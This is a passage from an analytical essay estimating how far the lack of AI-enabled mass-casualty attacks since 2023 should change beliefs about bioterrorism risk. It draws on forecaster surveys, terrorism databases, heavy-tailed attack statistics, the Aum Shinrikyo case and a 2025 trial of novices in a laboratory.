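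Even a drop to 49 per cent overstates the effect, because the higher rate applies only once AI is good enough. The Forecasting Research Institute found that OpenAI's closed model o3 matched the virologists in April 2025, although most participants hadn't expected this until after 2030. Counting from that month gives about 1.6 years, which moves the reader only from 50 per cent to 49.5.

The absence of an attack also cannot settle disagreements among forecasters. The 77 people in the follow-up survey estimated the chance of an outbreak in 2028 that caused 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005 per cent to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range. Even at 1 per cent a year, the chance of no such outbreak in 3.4 years would be 97 per cent.

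Some forecasts are higher, mainly because they cover more kinds of harm. In late 2025 the consensus on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's site was a 7 per cent chance that human bioengineering would cause a high-consequence biological event before 2030, but that includes diseases of animals and crops. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the median expert saw a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. The experts thought that such an event, if it happens at all, had a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Together these figures imply a rate of 3 or 4 per cent a year, so the experts would have expected six months without such an event. They also thought it more likely to come from faulty infrastructure or a cyberattack than from someone deliberately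 using AI as a weapon.

### What the silence rules out

The same formula gives an upper limit on the rate. If *rT* is 3, the chance of seeing no attack is only 5 per cent, so a rate above 3/*T* is hard to reconcile with having seen none. For 3.4 years, the limit is about 0.9 attacks a year.

That limit applies to attacks that a model as weak as Llama 2 could have enabled. The limit is much looser for more dangerous capabilities because they have been available for less time.

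| Capability | Years available to download | Highest rate compatible with no attack | Probability left for "one attack a year", starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive text | 3.4 | 0.9 a year | 3% |
| Routine hacking | 1.9 | 1.6 a year | 13% |
| Expert-level biology advice | 0.46 at most | 6.5 a year | 39% |
| Advanced exploit development | 0.27 | 11 a year | 43% |

The first row has the tightest limit but matters least, because fluent text alone was never likely to kill 100 people. In biology, where pessimists worry most, the absence of an attack so far doesn't rule out a rate of six a year. If open-weight models still can't give expert-level advice, the observation period hasn't begun and the absence of attacks sets no limit.

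Six a year would be more than the historical rate for all kinds of terrorism. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, counted 176 occasions between 1970 and 2014 when terrorists killed more than 100 people in one country on one day. HSToday reports an average of 4.2 such occasions a year from 1978 to 2013, then 26 in 2014.

If the earlier average still held, about 14 such attacks would have happened since July 2023 without any help from AI. If each had a one-in-five chance of visibly involving AI, the chance that none of them did would be about 4 per cent (0.8¹⁴). The absence of any known link is therefore decent evidence that AI has not become a routine, visible part of large terrorist attacks. But most attacks of this size don't need a chatbot, so it is weak evidence about whether AI can enable new ones.

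### Chemical and biological attacks before AI

The pessimists mainly fear a biological attack, and few have been recorded. *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes* (Carus 1998, later extended to the end of 2000) lists 180 confirmed cases in which criminals, terrorists or unidentified people used, acquired, threatened to use or took an interest in biological agents. Of these, 137 were threats or hoaxes. Only five terrorist groups had used or tried to use an agent, and only one is known to have harmed anybody. In 1984 the Rajneeshees, a religious cult in Oregon, contaminated restaurant salad bars and made about 751 people ill, but nobody died.

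START's database covers later years and other weapons. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) counts 593 events between 1990 and 2024 in which non-state groups or individuals with mostly ideological motives pursued chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, but only 28 of the 284 were biological, fewer than one a year. Events have generally become rarer since about 2000.

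Binder counts 546 known deaths from these weapons. Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023) counted 980 in *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear*, using an earlier version of the same database. Their count is probably higher because it includes people who died from other causes in the same attacks, such as explosions. Biological agents accounted for only 19 of the 980 deaths. The deadliest chemical case may be the murder of about 200 followers of a Ugandan cult in March 2000, though its exact circumstances are unclear.

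The database records 19 deaths in total from biological attacks between 1990 and 2020, so no attack in it killed 100 people. Thirty-one years without an attack that large give an upper limit on the rate of about 0.1 a year, or one a decade. That limit is far tighter than any from the AI years, but it is still more than six times the experts' higher estimate, which is for a much larger event.

A long period without an attack can be informative if a forecast made an attack likely enough. After the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995, and someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, several senior public figures predicted that terrorists would cause a mass-casualty event with such weapons within five or ten years. *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism* looks back on these predictions about 25 years after the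 Aum attack. If one of these figures meant an even chance of a biological attack that killed 100 people within ten years, then at that rate the 23 years without one that followed had only about a 20 per cent chance. This is a reason to discount similar predictions made today unless they explain what has changed, though it doesn't refute the earlier ones. Supporters of the vulnerable-world story say the change is that AI may supply the missing expertise.

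### Why most years look safe

A few attacks cause a large share of all deaths from terrorism. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, studied 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed more than five times as many people as the next largest, but they found that it was not a statistical outlier. Depending on the model, they estimated an 11 to 35 per cent chance of at least one attack that size somewhere in the world over those 40 years.

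Their reason is that attack sizes have a "heavy tail", meaning that very large attacks are rare but much less rare than a bell curve would imply. In one of their models, a power law, the chance that an attack kills at least *x* people is proportional to x^(−1.4) once *x* is above 10. An attack that kills at least 100 people is therefore about 25 times rarer than one that kills at least 10, and one that kills at least 1,000 is about 25 times rarer again.

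When attack sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution, decades without a huge attack are normal even if the risk is substantial. By Clauset and Woodard's estimates, the most likely outcome for 1968 to 2007 was no attack on the scale of 11 September. They also forecast a 19 to 46 per cent chance of another attack that large between 2012 and 2021, if terrorism continued at its 2007 level. None occurred, which is hardly evidence against their forecast, because they had given that outcome a 54 to 81 per cent chance.

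The smaller attacks are more useful. Clauset and Woodard reached a similar estimate when they used only data from before 11 September, so smaller attacks can help estimate the risk of a very large one. The same method can be tried on AI-linked attacks. Of the best-known attacks with a reported link to AI, only New Orleans and the Red Fort bombing killed at least ten people, and the link in New Orleans is doubtful. If each attack of that size has a 4 per cent chance of killing 100 or more, there is a 92 per cent chance that neither would. So it isn't surprising that no AI-linked attack has killed 100 people, given how few have killed ten.

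This extrapolation assumes that AI-assisted attacks resemble earlier ones. Clauset and Woodard assume that the process behind terrorism stays roughly the same, and they warn that technology could change it. In the vulnerable-world story, AI changes it by helping people move from car bombs to pathogens, and a curve fitted to earlier attacks can't show how likely that is.

Heavy tails can also lead to exaggerated estimates. In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) assume that there is one biological attack a year and that each tenfold rise in deaths makes an attack about three times rarer. One attack in ten would then kill at least 100 people, which implies about three such attacks between 1990 and 2020. The chance of none would be only 5 per cent, so their absence is fairly strong evidence against the extrapolation at this scale. It probably overestimates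 because it treats every attack as killing at least one person, when most kill nobody. Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves call the extrapolation naive and use it only for rough comparisons.

### Objections to the inference

All the figures so far depend on the assumption that an attack could have happened at any time in the period and that people would have known about AI's part in it. There are several reasons to doubt this. These doubts matter most for the claim of one attack a year, because we could infer hardly anything about the experts' estimates even if the assumption held.

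**Planning takes years.** Aum Shinrikyo worked on chemical and biological weapons from 1990 to 1995. If an AI-assisted attack takes two years to prepare, only 1.4 of the 3.4 years without one count as evidence, and the story of one attack a year has a probability of 20 per cent instead of 3. None of the time since mid-2026 would count for attacks that only became possible then.

The most damaging objection is that the capability is recent. If AI became dangerous only in June 2026, the story's probability is still 39 per cent, and if an attack also takes even six months to prepare, it goes back to 50 per cent.

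**Investigators may miss AI's role.** They would notice an attack that killed 100 people but might not find out that the attackers had used a model, especially in a war zone. If they miss the model's role in half of such attacks, the probability of the vulnerable-world story is still 15 per cent.

**Few people want mass death.** This may well be true, and it would explain why the rate of attacks is low. It doesn't weaken the inference that the rate is low, but it does weaken the further inference that AI can't help with an attack. An upper limit of 0.9 successful attacks a year is compatible with 90 attempts a year that each have a 1 per cent chance of success, and also with one attempt a year that has a 90 per cent chance. We can't distinguish between these very different cases from the absence of attacks alone.

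**Foiled plots may go unseen.** Police may have stopped plots and kept quiet about them. If they stop four in five attacks that would otherwise succeed, the upper limit of 0.9 successful attacks a year would be 4.4 without police intervention. This matters for estimating how many people are trying, but mostly not for predicting how many attacks will succeed, as long as police keep stopping about the same share.

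The table shows how far these objections can restore a reader's confidence that AI enables one mass-casualty attack a year, if the reader began at even odds.

| Assumption | Probability after the silence |
|---|---|
| No objection holds | 3% |
| Investigators miss half of AI's involvement | 15% |
| Attacks take two years to prepare | 20% |
| Both of these | 33% |
| The capability dates from June 2026 | 39% |
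| The capability dates from June 2026 and attacks take at least six months | 50% |

None of them raises the probability above 50 per cent. They can at most cancel the evidence from the absence of an attack.

### Survivors and extinction

A more philosophical objection is that nobody can observe their own extinction. Anyone who looks back finds that humanity has survived, however dangerous the past was, so on this view survival is no evidence that the danger was small.

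The objection hardly applies to the attacks discussed here, though how to reason about this is disputed. An attack that killed 100 people, or even 100,000, would leave billions alive to observe it. Even at Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation, 85 per cent of the world's population would survive. Suppose the chance of such an event had been 50 per cent. If we weight each outcome by the number of people left to observe it, the chance of finding oneself in a world where it happened is still 46 per cent. The correction becomes important only when nearly everyone dies.

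A long history without an accidental catastrophe offers little reassurance, because dangerous weapons usually come from directed search. Some people argue instead that our survival shows we are safe, since somebody or something would already have found any easy way to destroy the world. Nielsen discusses this argument in connection with Ice-9, an imaginary form of water that would ruin the planet if it ever appeared. Water has had billions of years to form it by accident and hasn't. But the molecules can be arranged in so many ways that chance has explored only a tiny fraction of them, while a person who understood water deeply could search in the right place. AI, if it helps at all, would help people with this kind of directed search.

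### Failed attempts are better evidence

When no attack happens, it is unclear which part of the story failed. Perhaps nobody tried, or somebody tried and couldn't do it, or the police stopped them first. A failed attempt at least shows that somebody wanted to attack, and investigators can often find out where it went wrong. Binder suggests that abandoned and failed plots may show more about terrorists' abilities than successful attacks do.

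A made-up example shows the difference in strength. Suppose one person thinks untrained attackers using AI succeed in a fifth of their attempts, and another thinks they succeed in one in 50. Ten attempts then come to light, and all of them failed. The chance of that is 11 per cent if the first person is right and 82 per cent if the second is, so a reader who started out thinking the two views equally likely should now give the first a 12 per cent chance. This reasoning only works if the attempts tested how much AI helps. If the police arrested the attackers before they had done any difficult work, we learn nothing from their failure about what AI could have done for them.

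Near misses can be stronger evidence in the other direction. If a failed attempt is ten times as likely to come close to succeeding under the first view as under the second, a single near miss raises an undecided reader's confidence in the first view from 50 to 91 per cent. A count of mass-casualty attacks would leave out this evidence, because nobody would have died.

Aum Shinrikyo is the most informative failed attempt at a mass-casualty attack so far. The cult had skilled scientists among its members and wanted to kill large numbers of people. It made sarin and killed about a dozen people in the Tokyo subway, but its biological programme failed. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) drew on interviews with leading members, some of them on death row (NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*). Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that trained people can follow a recipe for a chemical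 weapon, but biology requires "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011)).

This one case is evidence about several steps in the pessimists' argument. People who want mass death exist and can be well organised. Bleek, in *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts*, concludes that repeated failures did not deter the cult, which counts against the idea that such people give up easily. But money, training and determination were not enough, so the practical barriers were high in the early 1990s. The case can't show whether the cult would have overcome them with a patient AI adviser.

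Experiments can test that more directly. In 2025 the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three core laboratory tasks. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use AI models, including a few with their biological safeguards removed. In the first group 6.6 per cent completed all three tasks, compared with 5.2 per cent in the second, which is probably about five people and four. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit from the models of mid-2025, but it makes a very large one unlikely.

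The forecasters in the follow-up survey had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed. After they learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. One eight-week trial therefore lowered their estimate by a third, whereas 3.4 years without an epidemic should barely change it. Their median estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that a quarter of novices succeeded with AI and only 5 per cent without it.

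### Why has there been no attack?

Several explanations fit the silence about equally well, but they have different implications for stronger open-weight models.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What stronger open-weight models would do if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Models aren't good enough yet | The novices in 2025 did no better with AI | Raise the danger, perhaps quickly |
| Practical skill and materials are the real barrier | Aum's failure in biology, and the same trial | Raise the danger slowly, if someone guards the materials |
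| Hardly anyone wants mass death | Carus found at least two groups that clearly did | Add little, unless easier attacks tempt less determined people |
| Police and other defences stop the plots | More than half of the events in START's database never became attacks | Test whether defenders can cope with more plots |
| Attacks are still in preparation | Aum's five years of work | Make little difference to the attacks already under way |
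| Luck | None needed if the rate is 1.5 per cent a year | Depends on what the true rate is |

If AI really enables one mass-casualty attack a year, there was only a 3 per cent chance of seeing none so far, so luck is a poor explanation. The absence needs no explanation if the experts are roughly right, because a few years without an attack were always likely.

The first two explanations are the most important to tell apart and the hardest, because both predict that novices would have got little out of the models of 2025. Repeating the trial with newer models would separate them, since success rates should climb if the models were the problem and stay low if the barrier is practical skill. The forecasters expect a slow climb, to 7 per cent of the AI group in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. But forecasters have previously expected AI to take years longer than it did to match virologists on a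 test, and to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did. That pattern fits the second explanation better, though a single small trial is weak evidence.

Open-weight models most directly affect the explanation that defences have prevented an attack. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to suppose that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a live influenza virus, their median estimate of the yearly risk rose to 1.25 per cent. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if governments required companies that make genetic material to screen their customers and orders, and if AI companies had to keep their models' weights closed and had effective safeguards on them. That last condition no longer holds for near-frontier models, so if one of them ever enabled this many non-experts to make the virus, screening would have to provide most of the protection.
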